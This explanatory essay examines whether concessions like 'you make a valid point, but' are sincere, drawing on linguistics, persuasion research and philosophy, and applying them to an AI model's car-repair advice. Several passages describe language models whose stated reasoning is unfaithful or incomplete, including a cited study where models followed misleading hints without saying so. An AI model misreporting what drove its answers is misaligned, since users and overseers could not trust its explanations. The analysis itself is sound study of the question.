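# Whether "you make a valid point, but" can be sincere, and why the stated reasoning of AI systems is judged differently from that of people

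## What "you make a valid point, but" says, and what would make it sincere

A speaker makes a concession by granting that another person's point is right, wholly or in part, before making an opposing one. In English, concessions often begin with "you make a valid point, but", followed by the counterargument. Linguists and students of rhetoric have long been interested in concessions because a listener can hear them either as honest weighing or as a courtesy that softens a refusal. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT now write the same phrase to their users, which raises a further doubt about whether anything a language model writes about its reasoning describes how it reached its answer.

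Suppose a user asks a language model whether to repair or replace a twelve-year-old car. The car has failed its inspection because of its brakes, and the gearbox has begun to slip. The user mentions in passing that their brother, a mechanic, would scrap it. The model recommends replacing the car. The user objects that new brakes cost £900 and another car at least £8,000. The model answers, "You make a valid point that the repair is far cheaper, but the gearbox may not last another year, so I would still replace the car."

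### The shape of a concession

That answer follows a pattern that the linguists Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson describe in *Concessive patterns in conversation* (2000), based on about 200 examples from British and American talk, including radio phone-ins. One speaker makes a point, X. Another acknowledges that X is right, then makes a point of their own, Y, which at least potentially contrasts with X. In the car example, X is the price of the repair and Y is the gearbox. For Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson, acknowledging a point does not have to mean giving in, so a model that grants the price and keeps its advice has not yet done anything odd.

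Often the speaker grants less than X. In one of their recordings, two men in New York, Charles and Steve, lament the spread of Starbucks, which Steve expects to drive out small coffeehouses in cities like Minneapolis. Charles says that even the privately owned places in New York are characterless. Steve agrees about the ones outside Greenwich Village but says there are some nice ones inside it. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson call this partitioning and count its frequency among their most striking findings. Speakers can split a claim by place, as Steve does, or by time, amount, type, or appearance versus reality.

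When a speaker grants one half of a contrast, the listener can easily guess the other half. In a phone call from the same collection, Bee says that Ava is at home. Ava agrees that she is, physically anyway, and Bee adds that she isn't there mentally. So a model that wrote "the repair is cheaper this year" would have granted only part of the user's point, and most readers would expect an objection about next year.

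The order of the points also matters. "I would still replace it, though the repair is certainly cheaper" contains the same two points, but when a full concession comes last, the conversation tends to continue from there and the speaker can sound as if they are backing down. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson also note that "yeah, but" has in many uses lost most or all of its force as a concession. They suggest listening to the intonation of a bare "yeah", since one spoken as a phrase of its own is more likely to be a real acknowledgement, but someone reading a typed reply can't hear the intonation.

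Why is it not a contradiction to grant the objection and keep the conclusion? Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, a study of an online debating forum, give the logical form, which they take from earlier work in linguistics. In an indirect concession there are two premises that point to opposite conclusions:

- A suggests C: the dress is gorgeous, so it is worth buying.
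- B suggests not-C: the dress is expensive, so it is not worth buying.

A suggests C but does not prove it. A gorgeous dress is worth buying if nothing else counts against it, so a shopper can fully accept that the dress is gorgeous (A) and still reject the conclusion that she should buy it (C). The linguist Ducrot gives an even plainer example in *Slovenian Lectures*: "Peter doesn't know all wines but he does know some." The two halves do not conflict, and anyone who hears the first will normally infer the second. But they point to different verdicts on Peter, the first unfavourable and the second favourable, and for Ducrot "but" serves to bring out those directions.

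A direct concession leaves out B. In "This dress is gorgeous, but I am not buying it", the speaker grants A and then denies what A led the listener to expect. The model's version would be "You're right about the price, but I would still replace the car." This is a worse reply for the user than the original, because the user can argue with the original by having the gearbox inspected or asking whether a doubtful gearbox is really worth £7,000. After the direct version, the user has to guess what outweighed the price.

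Musi and colleagues also observe that the point conceded is old information, since the other speaker has just raised it, and that the approval is new. The user already knew what the brakes would cost, so the model's first sentence adds only the word "valid", and if that approval is empty, the concession is empty too.

### Belief, influence and report

People who ask whether a concession was sincere may be asking whether the speaker believes the conceded point, whether that point affected the speaker's conclusion, or whether the speaker's account of that effect is accurate.

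Someone who sincerely calls the price a valid point believes both that the repair costs less and that the lower cost is a reason to repair. A rich uncle who thinks money should never affect such decisions accepts the first but not the second, so if he says "valid point", he is being polite rather than sincere.

Influence is harder to judge, because a point can have influence without changing the conclusion. The price may have made a clear case into a close one, or turned "replace it" into "replace it before the winter". To find out, we can ask whether the advice would have been different if the brakes had cost £90. If it would have been exactly the same at any price, the price had no influence, even if the speaker warmly acknowledged it.

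The wording of a concession encourages listeners to skip this check. CNRS's *Concession*, an entry in the French research organisation's dictionary of argumentation, distinguishes negotiated concessions, in which the arguer lowers a demand or gives up a sub-point, from purely linguistic ones ("certainly C, but A"), in which the arguer's position doesn't change. Yet the wording alone produces the same effect as a negotiated concession. Listeners assume that the speaker compared the opposing arguments with their own and found their own better, even though such a comparison often leaves no trace in what the speaker says. Some speakers concede for show and count on that assumption, but the entry adds that a linguistic concession is not always lip service. The phrase "valid point, but" is therefore poor evidence that the point did or didn't influence the speaker.

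"I took the cost into account, but the gearbox outweighed it" is also a report of how the decision was made, and that report can be false even when every statement about cars in the reply is true.

In people, belief in a point, its influence on a decision and an accurate report of that influence can easily occur separately. A committee member who believes a colleague's objection about cost, but made up her mind a week ago, is wrong to tell him that she weighed it carefully, because it had no influence on her decision. A landlord can be influenced by a tenant's complaint about noise that he thinks is nonsense, if he says "fair enough" to keep the peace and takes £20 off the rent because of it. And a friend who says "you're right about the cost, and it makes no difference to me" believes the point and accurately reports that it has no influence.

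### Where a language model's reasoning appears

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, then train it further to give useful replies. To choose each token, the model runs a long numerical calculation on the user's messages and everything it has already written. Nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from the numbers in that calculation.

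The chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in words before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought first. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who use Claude, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping approaches that fail. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, the chain of thought can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can shape the final answer, for example by including a sum that the model then uses in its reply.

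The final answer is a separate text addressed to the user, and concessions normally appear there. In the car example, the chain of thought might mention the price, the gearbox and the brother who is a mechanic, while the final answer mentions only the price and the gearbox. The model can produce an answer that doesn't match its chain of thought, and in practice it often does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve reasoning models questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer.

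Young could compare the two texts because the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them and read everything they produce. Users of the best-known commercial models cannot read the original chain of thought. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and many of its models return no text from the chain of thought by default. OpenAI also does not return the raw reasoning text through its API. If the brother is missing from a summary, a user trying to check a concession cannot tell whether the model left him out of its chain of thought or the summariser dropped him.

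### Sincere, faithful, complete

These words apply to different things, and much confusion comes from using one where another belongs.

A statement is sincere if the speaker holds the view it expresses, even if the speaker knows little about what caused that view. Whether a language model holds views depends on one's theory of sincerity. For now, we can use a minimal definition, in which a model holds a view if it treats the point the same way elsewhere, such as in its chain of thought or when a different user asks about it.

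Stated reasoning is faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process, the one that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) take a similar definition from Jacovi and Goldberg in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Young distinguishes faithfulness from acknowledgement, which is only the presence of certain words in a text. A reply can contain the word "brother" and still misstate how the brother's opinion affected the answer.

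Stated reasoning is complete if it names every factor that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava doubt that any explanation in ordinary language could fully meet this standard, because something is lost when a calculation spread across a whole network is put into a sequence of sentences. They offer a more practical standard, which is that an explanation should be detailed enough for an outside observer to work out the same answer from it. An explanation that meets this standard may still leave out a cue that affected the model, since the observer may reach the answer without it.

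The car shows how each can hold without the other two. Suppose that the gearbox and the brother's opinion both moved the model's advice, and that the price made no difference. (With a real model it would take experiments to establish this.)

The model might concede the point about price, which it consistently treats as true and relevant, and then explain that newer cars protect their passengers better in a crash, which it also consistently treats as true. The reply is sincere, but it is neither faithful nor complete, because crash protection played no part in the advice and the reply omits the two things that did. When a person gives a sincere but false account like this, psychologists call it confabulation.

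Now suppose the chain of thought contains a calculation that the brakes will cost several times £900, which wipes out the saving. The model still calls the price a valid point, which is insincere, and gives the gearbox as its reason for replacing the car. That stated reason is faithful, because the gearbox did influence the advice, but it is incomplete, because the brother also influenced it.

Or the model might praise the same price that it has just calculated to be wrong, name the gearbox and the brother, and add that the price nearly changed its advice. The reply now includes every factor that mattered, but it also presents one that did not matter as almost decisive. The account is therefore complete but unfaithful, and the praise is as insincere as before.

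A reply with all three properties would have to be something like this: "The repair is cheaper, which is a reason to do it, but the price didn't affect my advice. The gearbox and your brother's opinion did." A user might well find that ruder than the original.

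## The view that the concession is a tactic

A suspicious listener hears "you make a valid point, but" as a tactic. On this view, people grant points to look fair and put the other person at ease, which makes the conclusion they already wanted easier to accept. The listener only has to think that the speaker would have said the same words whether or not the point influenced their thinking, not that the speaker is lying.

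### Advice from the rhetoricians

Teachers of rhetoric have recommended conceding since Roman times and have been open about why. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson trace the advice through *The New Rhetoric*, a twentieth-century treatise on argument by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, back to Quintilian, who taught oratory in first-century Rome. Quintilian advised speakers never to refute opponents in a way that makes them look like poor advocates. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca add that a speaker who gives up some claims can defend the rest more easily and also "exhibits his sense of fair play and his objectivity". But a speaker can appear fair without being so, and an advocate in court knows from the time he takes the case which side he will end up on.

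Both benefits appear in the car example. Once the model has granted that the repair is cheaper, it looks even-handed and no longer has to defend the cost of another car. The user has used up their best argument, because anything more they say about money repeats what the model has already accepted.

A long concession can also strengthen the counterargument that follows. In a British radio phone-in that Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson transcribed, a caller named Mrs Etchalls prefers prison to electronic bleepers for convicted criminals. She says that anyone who sees a bleeper knows the wearer has done something, whereas people might think a prisoner had gone on holiday. The presenter, Dick Hatch, agrees at length that the wearer would have to spend a lot of time indoors, put on a large muffler, or pretend to have a stiff neck and wear a big pink support. But he says he would still prefer that to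 prison, which must be soul-destroying. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson comment that building up the other side's case first makes the counterargument "all the more devastating". The muffler and the pink support also make Mrs Etchalls's worry look a little silly, which may have helped Hatch just as much, though he and Mrs Etchalls never agreed.

People also concede when they have no interest in winning. The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz observed in the 1980s that speakers often put a weak agreement before a disagreement, because open disagreement can disrupt a conversation. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, everyone has "face", a public self-image that they want others to respect, and contradicting people threatens it. Speakers therefore look for ways to seem to agree, such as token agreement, a "yes" before what amounts to a "no". If the "yes" serves only this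 purpose, the listener can infer that the speaker wants to stay on good terms, but not what the speaker thinks of the point.

Phrases of this kind lose their meaning with use. "With respect" now often introduces a remark that shows no respect. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson noted that "yeah, but" is likewise often said without real agreement.

### Show concessions

Antaki and Wetherell (1999), in *Show concessions*, describe how a speaker can concede something and come out stronger. They set aside the ordinary case in which a speaker gives in and admits to having been wrong. In the pattern that interests them, a speaker makes a claim, concedes something against it and then reasserts it. Antaki (2023), in *Show concession*, gives a simplified example from their data, in which a New Zealander is talking about the national character:

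- Claim: New Zealanders "aren't spoilt" in the way the speaker thinks Americans are.
- Concession: "all right, there's always ... extremes, there are a few"
- Reassertion: "but basically the average New Zealander is unspoilt."

The claim is sweeping, and the obvious objection is that some New Zealanders are spoilt. The speaker raises it first, and so can call the spoilt ones "extremes" and say there are only "a few" of them. "All right" makes this sound like a reply, although nobody has objected. After "but", the speaker restates the claim as one about the average, which is easier to defend because a handful of spoilt people can't disprove it. A listener who then mentions a spoilt New Zealander is repeating what the speaker has already admitted. As Antaki puts it, the speaker has trivialised the objection before anyone could raise it.

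*Showtime!* (2018), a University of Turku blog essay that closely examines the 1999 article, lists the words that usually signal this move. Speakers open the concession with words like "of course", "sure", "fair enough" or "granted", and return to their claim with "but", "nevertheless" or "anyway". If they take too long to return, or the restated claim doesn't sound enough like the original, listeners miss the connection and the speaker has simply conceded.

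In the car example, the model recommends replacing the car, grants the user's objection that the repair is cheaper, and then recommends replacing the car again. Because the user raised the objection, the model had no chance to pick an easy one. In *Concession and reassertion*, Lindström and Londen found the same pattern in Swedish conversations, both when speakers thought of the concession themselves and when another person drew it out of them.

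Antaki and Wetherell also describe ways of using the concession to attack. In a Trojan Horse, the speaker puts a caricature of the other side into the conceded part, as the model would if it wrote, "Of course, if you care about nothing but money, the repair is cheaper." A cheapener is an endorsement phrased so that it counts for little. In a sting in the tail, the speaker returns to the original claim by overturning what they just granted.

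*Showtime!* gives an example from the first American presidential debate of 2008. John McCain had been talking about accountability and his call for a financial regulator to resign. Barack Obama answered that McCain was "absolutely right" about the need for more responsibility, but that the country needed it not only in a crisis. He then reminded the audience that ten days earlier McCain had called the fundamentals of the economy sound. The essay classes this as both a Trojan Horse and a sting in the tail. The second label fits better, because Obama accepted McCain's standard and judged him by it, without caricaturing what he had said.

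### Whether conceding changes minds

If people concede in order to persuade, concessions should persuade, or at least appear to. Two groups of researchers have tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

Musi and colleagues compared winning comments with losing ones on similar topics from the same discussions. They took passages containing "but", "though", "however" or "while" and counted those in which the writer first accepted another user's point. An expert who labelled about 1,000 passages found 99 such concessions in winning comments and 130 in losing ones. Paid online workers labelled two more samples of 1,220 passages each, and the expert settled the closest cases. The first of these samples had 78 concessions in winning comments and 101 in losing ones, and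 the second had 85 and 83. Only the difference between 78 and 101 was statistically significant.

The raw counts make conceding look more harmful than it was, because the losing comments contained more of the four words to begin with, about 7,500 against 5,500 in the whole dataset. Winning comments had 42% of these words and 43% of the concessions the expert found, which is roughly what one would expect if conceding made no difference.

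Musi and colleagues suspect that the forum's rules are the reason. Users must be civil and engage with the poster's view, so posters may read a concession as a routine courtesy. The researchers also ran their software on comments from Yahoo News, where annotators had judged which comments contained persuasive language or an attempt to persuade. The software found concessions in 49.4% of the persuasive comments and 33% of the others. It made many mistakes, so this is only weak evidence that conceding can look persuasive to bystanders even where it fails to persuade the person addressed.

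In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) found nearly the opposite in 3,051 original posts and almost 300,000 comments from the same forum. They had a language model label each reply for ten strategies, such as conceding, showing empathy or challenging assumptions. They also had a language model read each discussion up to a random point and forecast whether the poster would award a delta. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor.

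| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

The other five strategies had no significant effect. In a simple logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.86 would mean that conceding multiplies the odds of a delta by about 2.4. The figure is harder to interpret here because the model also multiplies each strategy by the forecast, so the effect of conceding depends on how promising the discussion already looked.

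The researchers reached such different answers about the same forum partly because they counted different things. Musi and colleagues define a concession as a passage that accepts a point and then continues to argue. Freeborn and colleagues also include offering compromises and finding common ground. For example, a poster might want to ban cars from every town, and someone might reply, "What if the ban covered only the centres?" That reply fits the broader category even if it grants nothing first. It may also earn a delta more easily, because the poster has to give up less to accept it.

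The two studies also made different comparisons. Musi and colleagues compared winners with losers from the same discussion, so each pair shared a poster and much the same subject. Freeborn and colleagues did not control for topic, reply length or position in the thread. People may concede more readily to a poster who seems reasonable, and a reasonable poster is easier to persuade. Or the poster may have begun to give way before anyone offered a compromise. The forecast should have accounted for some of this, but even after Freeborn and colleagues adjusted it, it scored slightly worse than their simple reference forecast.

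The labels in both studies are also rough. Freeborn and colleagues checked a sample of 200 replies by eye and found the concession labels convincing, but had not finished a formal comparison with human judges. The workers in the earlier study agreed only fairly well. Random labelling mistakes tend to hide real differences, so Musi and colleagues may have missed a modest benefit.

Neither study can show that conceding changes people's minds, because the writers chose for themselves whether to concede. Those who did may have had better arguments or taken more trouble. To isolate the effect of the concession, researchers would have to send the same argument, with and without it, to randomly chosen readers. A 2009 study by the psychologist Christopher Wolfe and two coauthors, which Musi and colleagues mention, came close. Readers gave better ratings to texts that raised and rebutted opposing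 arguments, but conceding a point before the rebuttal did not make them think any better of the argument.

### A recipe for sounding receptive

The view that the concession is a tactic gets better support from experiments on receptiveness, which is wording that shows engagement with an opposing view. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that scores text for it and turned the results into a "receptiveness recipe" that people can learn. Other people saw writers who followed the recipe as better partners for future work and found their messages more persuasive.

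Four years later, much of the team retrained the program on replies from 2,860 writers for *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2024). Each writer had answered someone who disagreed with them, either about confrontations between police and minority suspects or about how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. The researchers had told some to write naturally and others to come across as receptive. 5,454 raters, who also disagreed with the writers, judged how receptive the replies were.

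The new program gave the largest weights to agreement (0.263) and acknowledgement (0.255), in phrases such as "you are right" and "I understand". The next largest weight, 0.047, was for phrases that mark a statement as the writer's own opinion. Hedges and positive words also raised a reply's score, while "not", "never", "just" and "simply" lowered it.

A handout from Northwestern University, based on this kind of finding, recommends plenty of acknowledgement and hedging, and tells readers to limit negation and explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". A suspicious reader will notice that anyone who follows this advice will sound more open while giving fewer reasons. The updated program gives reasoning words a weight of only −0.004, however, so there is little evidence for limiting them. In slides from Harvard Kennedy School, a writer whose reply scored at the 96th percentile grants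 that "real problems exist" and then suggests, with both "possibly" and "sometimes", that people are looking in the wrong places. Another, at the 2nd percentile, argues that hostility makes police afraid to enter some neighbourhoods, which leaves the residents to fend for themselves. The second writer is blunter and makes a much more definite argument.

The benefits seem to be real but mostly social. In their 2020 paper, Yeomans and colleagues report that government executives whose partners rated them as more receptive also struck those partners as better teammates and advisers. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In three experiments for the 2024 paper, with plans published in advance, training one person in the recipe led an untrained political opponent to write more receptively too, and to think better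 of both the trained person and that person's side. These findings don't show that the opponent's view of the issue changed. Raters who find a message more persuasive are also judging the message, and may keep their own opinion.

Francesca Gino, a coauthor of the 2020 paper, has had other papers retracted over problems with their data. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research, the Many Co-Authors Project Could Provide Clarity* describes how a group of her coauthors responded by setting up the Many Co-Authors project to review their joint work with her. The project asked all 143 of her coauthors where the data for each study came from. It publishes their answers without vetting them, so even a reassuring entry for the 2020 paper would not prove that its data are sound.

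Gino did not co-write the 2024 paper. For that paper, Yeomans and colleagues reused the texts and ratings from the 2020 recipe experiment and publicly posted their data and code. Reusing the data does not verify them, and any fault in them would carry over to the updated program. The 2024 experiments are less exposed to this problem because new participants gave their opinions of one another directly. A reader who distrusts the 2020 paper can still conclude from these experiments that receptive wording makes a good impression on opponents.

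### When conceding costs the speaker

Yeomans and colleagues considered that an opponent might take a receptive speaker's hedging and acknowledgement as signs of weakness and argue more forcefully. They found the reverse in online courses, where students tended to answer receptive posts with receptive comments. The link was small among students who disagreed politically, with a standardised coefficient of 0.11. It fell to 0.06 once the researchers allowed for the tone of the thread and the commenter's habits.

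The speaker's own side may be less forgiving. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* reports experiments by Hussein and Wheeler. Participants admired members of their own party who listened to a fellow member with contrary views, but disapproved of those who listened to someone from the other party with the same views. So a politician who says "my opponent makes a valid point" on television may please her opponent but annoy the voters she needs.

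That example goes a little beyond the evidence. Stafford explains in *The costs of being open-minded* that the people participants judged had taken steps to learn about the other side, such as reading an article or following a social media account. They had not conceded a point in an argument. Someone who says "valid point, but" returns to their own side, and supporters may forgive the concession if a good enough objection follows.

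Wording alone can also backfire. Musi and colleagues cite research in which hedges made scientific writing more persuasive but other kinds of message less persuasive. A speaker who uses such wording everywhere will therefore sometimes be less persuasive. This is a problem for the view that concessions are purely a technique, although people do keep using techniques that work only some of the time.

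### Useful and sincere

The main objection to the suspicious view is that a concession can be both useful and sincere. The rhetoricians' case is almost entirely about what the speaker gains, and a speaker who meant every word would gain just as much. Even *Showtime!*, which calls the show concession "weasel 101", ends with its author sure that Obama respected McCain. Obama probably also believed that the country needed more responsibility.

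Lindström and Londen take the objection further, arguing that people use conceding and reasserting to reason in conversation generally, not only to win debates. Someone who makes a claim, sees an exception and returns to the claim may simply be thinking aloud, as the New Zealander could have been. "The average New Zealander is unspoilt" is more careful than the original statement, so a speaker who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to prefer it.

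Concessions may even persuade because they help people reason together. In a companion paper, *Change My View*, Freeborn and colleagues discuss a poster who thinks that a well-paid, unpleasant job is better than a badly paid, enjoyable one. An unsuccessful critic begins by criticizing this reasoning. The successful critic begins with "Beyond a point you are right", agrees that a rise from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably be worth a duller job, and only then argues that money matters less once a person is comfortable.

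Their explanation is that evidence reaches a conclusion by way of background beliefs, such as whether the person offering it is reliable. If two people agree about everything except that background belief, then after they have seen the evidence:

*gap on the conclusion = (probability of the conclusion if the background belief is true − its probability if the belief is false) × gap on the background belief*

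Suppose the critic describes turning down a better-paid job and being happier for it. Both people think the enjoyable job is 80% likely to be the better choice if the critic is a reliable guide, and 30% likely if not. The critic is 90% sure of being a reliable guide and the poster only 30% sure, so they put the overall chance that the enjoyable job is better at 75% and 45%. If the concession persuades the poster that the critic understands the value of money, and the poster's trust rises to 70%, the poster's estimate rises to 65% and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10. It is rational for the poster to give more weight to evidence from someone who seems to understand the problem.

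The suspicious reader can accept all of this and still point out that the poster's trust rose because of what the critic said, and would have risen just as much if the critic had not meant it.

A listener can't tell a sincere concession from a tactical one by the wording alone. Many of the writers in the receptiveness studies sounded receptive because a researcher had told them to. Two raters comparing the same pair of replies put them in the same order only about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the speaker may not help much either, because the executives' opinions of their own receptiveness did not match their partners' opinions.

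As more people learn the phrase, it becomes harder to judge whether a speaker means it. If honest and tactical speakers say "you make a valid point, but" equally often, hearing it doesn't help a listener tell them apart. When the model calls the price of the repair a valid point, the user with the twelve-year-old car can't tell from those words whether the model is sincere, and the suspicious reader can't conclude from them that anyone was faking.

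## The view that the concession reports a real weighing of reasons

Most decisions have drawbacks. Someone choosing between repairing a car and replacing it, for example, will have to accept some either way. If somebody then mentions one of those drawbacks, the honest reply is to agree that it is a drawback and keep to the choice, which in English is often expressed as "you make a valid point, but". On the charitable view, the phrase is common because people are often in that position.

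### Reasons that count and still lose

In philosophy, a pro tanto reason, from the Latin for "to that extent", is one that counts but can lose to other reasons. Shelly Kagan, quoted by the online course provider Sophia, says that such a reason has "genuine weight" even when it is outweighed. Kagan was correcting W. D. Ross's older term, "prima facie" duties, which suggests duties that only look real at first glance.

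This difference affects which concession is appropriate. Suppose the £900 quote for the brakes turns out to cover only the front pair. Then repairing the car would save less than it seemed to, and "I see why you'd think that, but" is the right reply. If the quote is correct, "you make a valid point, but" is the right reply, because the low price is a reason to repair the car and remains one even after the owner has sensibly bought another car.

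The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives a starker example. It would presumably be wrong to kill one innocent person to save two strangers, but permissible to kill one to save a billion. The victim has the same right to life in both cases. Someone who accepts the second killing and says "he had a right to live, but" is not pretending to care about that right, and it would be worse to deny that he had it.

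Only some kinds of argument allow a concession to report a real weighing of reasons. According to the French dictionary of argumentation from the research laboratory ICAR, debating games in Aristotle's tradition ignored concessions because the players treated each statement as either wholly true or wholly false. Practical arguments usually give several separate reasons, none of them conclusive, and may admit reasons on the other side. Theorists call these conductive arguments, and van Laar (2014) notes that many recent discussions of them involve "counterconsiderations", or reasons against the conclusion. *Even Though*, a paper on how speakers introduce such reasons, argues that some uses of "even though" make the most sense if the speaker really is weighing pros and cons. Listeners may still doubt that this is true of many other uses.

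Some objections cannot be outweighed, however. If the user has only £2,000 and cannot borrow more, they cannot buy an £8,000 car. "Valid point, but I would still buy it" is then bad advice, even if the model grants the point sincerely.

### What an objection should do to confidence

When people disagree about what will happen, there is a rule for how far an objection should change someone's view. Weighing reasons is then more than a metaphor, though it can sound like an empty one because considerations such as a price and a gearbox have no common scale.

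Suppose the user's brother, the mechanic, thinks the gearbox is 85% likely to fail within a year. As odds, that is 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. The user objects that the gearbox fluid was low, which can cause slipping on its own. Suppose also that low fluid is twice as common among slipping gearboxes that last the year as among those that fail. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the view is right ÷ chance of the evidence if the view is wrong)*

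The fraction is one half, so the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, or a probability of 74%. The brother should say something like "You're right about the fluid, but I still expect it to fail." He would be ignoring evidence if he dismissed the fluid, but failure is still almost three times as likely as not, so changing sides would be an overreaction.

If he had started at 60%, his odds would have been 1.5 to 1. The same objection would cut them to 0.75 to 1, or about 43%. He should then expect the gearbox to last, and the same sentence about the fluid would be a mistake. To still expect the gearbox to fail after an objection this strong, he would have to start above two-thirds.

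| Confidence at the start | After one such objection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 83% | 70% |
| 85% | 74% | 59% | 41% |
| 60% | 43% | 27% | 16% |

The later columns assume that the objections are independent. Three versions of the point about the fluid count only once.

The brother might also have checked the fluid before he said 85%. In that case he learns nothing new from the objection and should stay at 85%, because lowering his estimate would count the same fact twice. He can still grant the point, though it would be more helpful to add that he had already allowed for it.

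His advice can also change while his forecast stays the same. If he thinks replacing the car makes sense only when the gearbox is at least 80% likely to fail, then at 74% he should still expect it to fail but recommend the repair. He would be right to say "valid point, but it will probably fail", but wrong to add that he would still replace the car.

### How a real concession shows

The brother can't halve his odds without knowing the reason for halving them. A speaker who sincerely concedes a point therefore says what they are granting, as in "low fluid could explain the slipping", and not just "good point", which could follow any objection.

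If the point was new to the speaker, it should also lower their confidence or narrow their claim. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson recorded someone narrowing a claim in mid-sentence. Charles has described a French friend, Didier, as a kind of cabaret artist, and Steve begins to ask where he performs. Charles starts to say that Didier doesn't do it professionally, breaks off mid-word, and admits that he does, or has at least had a couple of engagements. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson describe putting the denial before the concession as a subtle way for speakers to correct themselves. In the car example, the model might narrow its advice to "replace it, unless an inspection shows that the gearbox is sound".

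A speaker who means a concession also keeps to it later. Suppose the model grants that cost matters and then, two messages later, recommends a £14,000 car without mentioning the price. The reason it accepted no longer affects its advice. Once the brother has granted that low fluid could explain the slipping, he can't go back to citing the slipping as proof that the gearbox is worn out. The suspicious listener noticed that a concession leaves the other person without their best argument, but it also rules out some arguments for the person who concedes.

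The table shows that a concession can matter even when the conclusion stays the same. If the brother starts out 85% sure that the gearbox will fail, he can accept two objections of this strength and still expect it to fail, but a third lowers his confidence to 41%. If he grants all three as new and independent points and sounds as sure as he did at the start, he can't have given them the weight he claimed to. Each concession brings him closer to having to change his mind, so an owner who has won two of them has made progress even though the brother still predicts failure.

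The reply has a limit, because only the speaker can know their starting confidence. Someone who began at 74% and never moved can claim to have come down from 85%. The arithmetic shows that conceding a point can lower a speaker's confidence without changing their conclusion, but not whether this happened in a particular case.

### Conceding in order to agree

Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson found that a concession outside a debate can help people agree, though it may also be mere politeness. In one recording, Connie and Vera discuss Vera's father, who is suffering after a knee operation. Vera's mother has persuaded Vera that the operation may have been unnecessary. When Connie begins to explain the mother's attitude, Vera finishes the sentence by saying that her mother is probably just jealous. Connie answers "maybe that too", but says that the mother can't handle people close to her being in pain.

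The word "too" allows both explanations to be true, since a jealous woman may also find it hard to watch her husband suffer. Couper-Kuhlen and Thompson paraphrase such concessions as "We're both right, but let's look at things my way". Connie still prefers her own explanation, so she hasn't conceded much, but she doesn't need to refute Vera's.

Partial concessions can also bring people together. In the coffeehouse conversation, Steve limits the complaint to places outside Greenwich Village. Charles accepts this more accurate version of his own claim, repeating "outside of the Village, yeah" and agreeing that nobody would want to lose the nice places inside it. The two then keep complaining together about chrome and black chairs. Lindström and Londen likewise conclude from Swedish conversations that conceding and reasserting helps speakers acknowledge one another's views and reach agreement.

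These are close readings of selected examples, so they don't show how often people concede this way. But they make it hard to argue that the form is inherently a debating trick.

### What sincerity requires

A speaker might weigh a point properly and still say something insincere about it. The usual account of sincerity comes from the philosopher John Searle, who held in 1969 that each kind of speech act expresses a state of mind, and that the speaker is sincere if they are in that state. An assertion expresses a belief, thanks express gratitude and a promise expresses an intention.

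Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, tests Searle's condition on people who are wrong about their own minds. Michael mistakenly believes he likes cherries and, when asked, says, "Cherries, yummy." Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes she doesn't. She wants to get into ice-cream factories to stop production, and the guards admit only people who like vanilla, so she says, "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy." By Searle's condition, Sara is sincere and Michael isn't. Many people would say the reverse, because Michael is trying to tell the truth about himself and Sara is trying to deceive the guards.

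Michael Ridge proposed an account that fits those judgements. As Eriksson explains it, speakers are sincere if they believe they are in the state of mind that they believe their words express. They can therefore be sincere even when they are mistaken about what their words express. In Eriksson's example, Elvis offends Priscilla and feels ashamed but not regretful. He thinks that "sorry" expresses shame, so his apology is sincere on Ridge's account. A person's confabulated explanation of a choice is also sincere on this account, as long as they believe it.

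Eriksson thinks that when people praise sincerity they often have something more demanding in mind. On the account he develops, a sincere speaker

- believes that she is in the state of mind she takes her words to express;
- wants the listener to believe this because of what she says;
- does not want the listener to infer that she is in a state of mind she thinks she isn't in;
- has proper justification for expressing that state of mind.

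The condition about inference covers cases like that of St Athanasius, who was rowing along a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said, and rowed on. He believed what he said, but he knew they would conclude that he did not know where Athanasius was. Similarly, a speaker who says "valid point" may believe that the repair is cheaper, but say so in the hope that the listener will wrongly think the price affected her decision. She passes Searle's and Ridge's tests but fails Eriksson's.

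The condition about justification comes from the case of David, who has promised his wife many times to stop being unfaithful. Each time he believes he will stop, but by now his record gives him good reason to doubt it. A manager who says "good point, I'll bear it in mind" at every meeting, and has never done so, is in much the same position.

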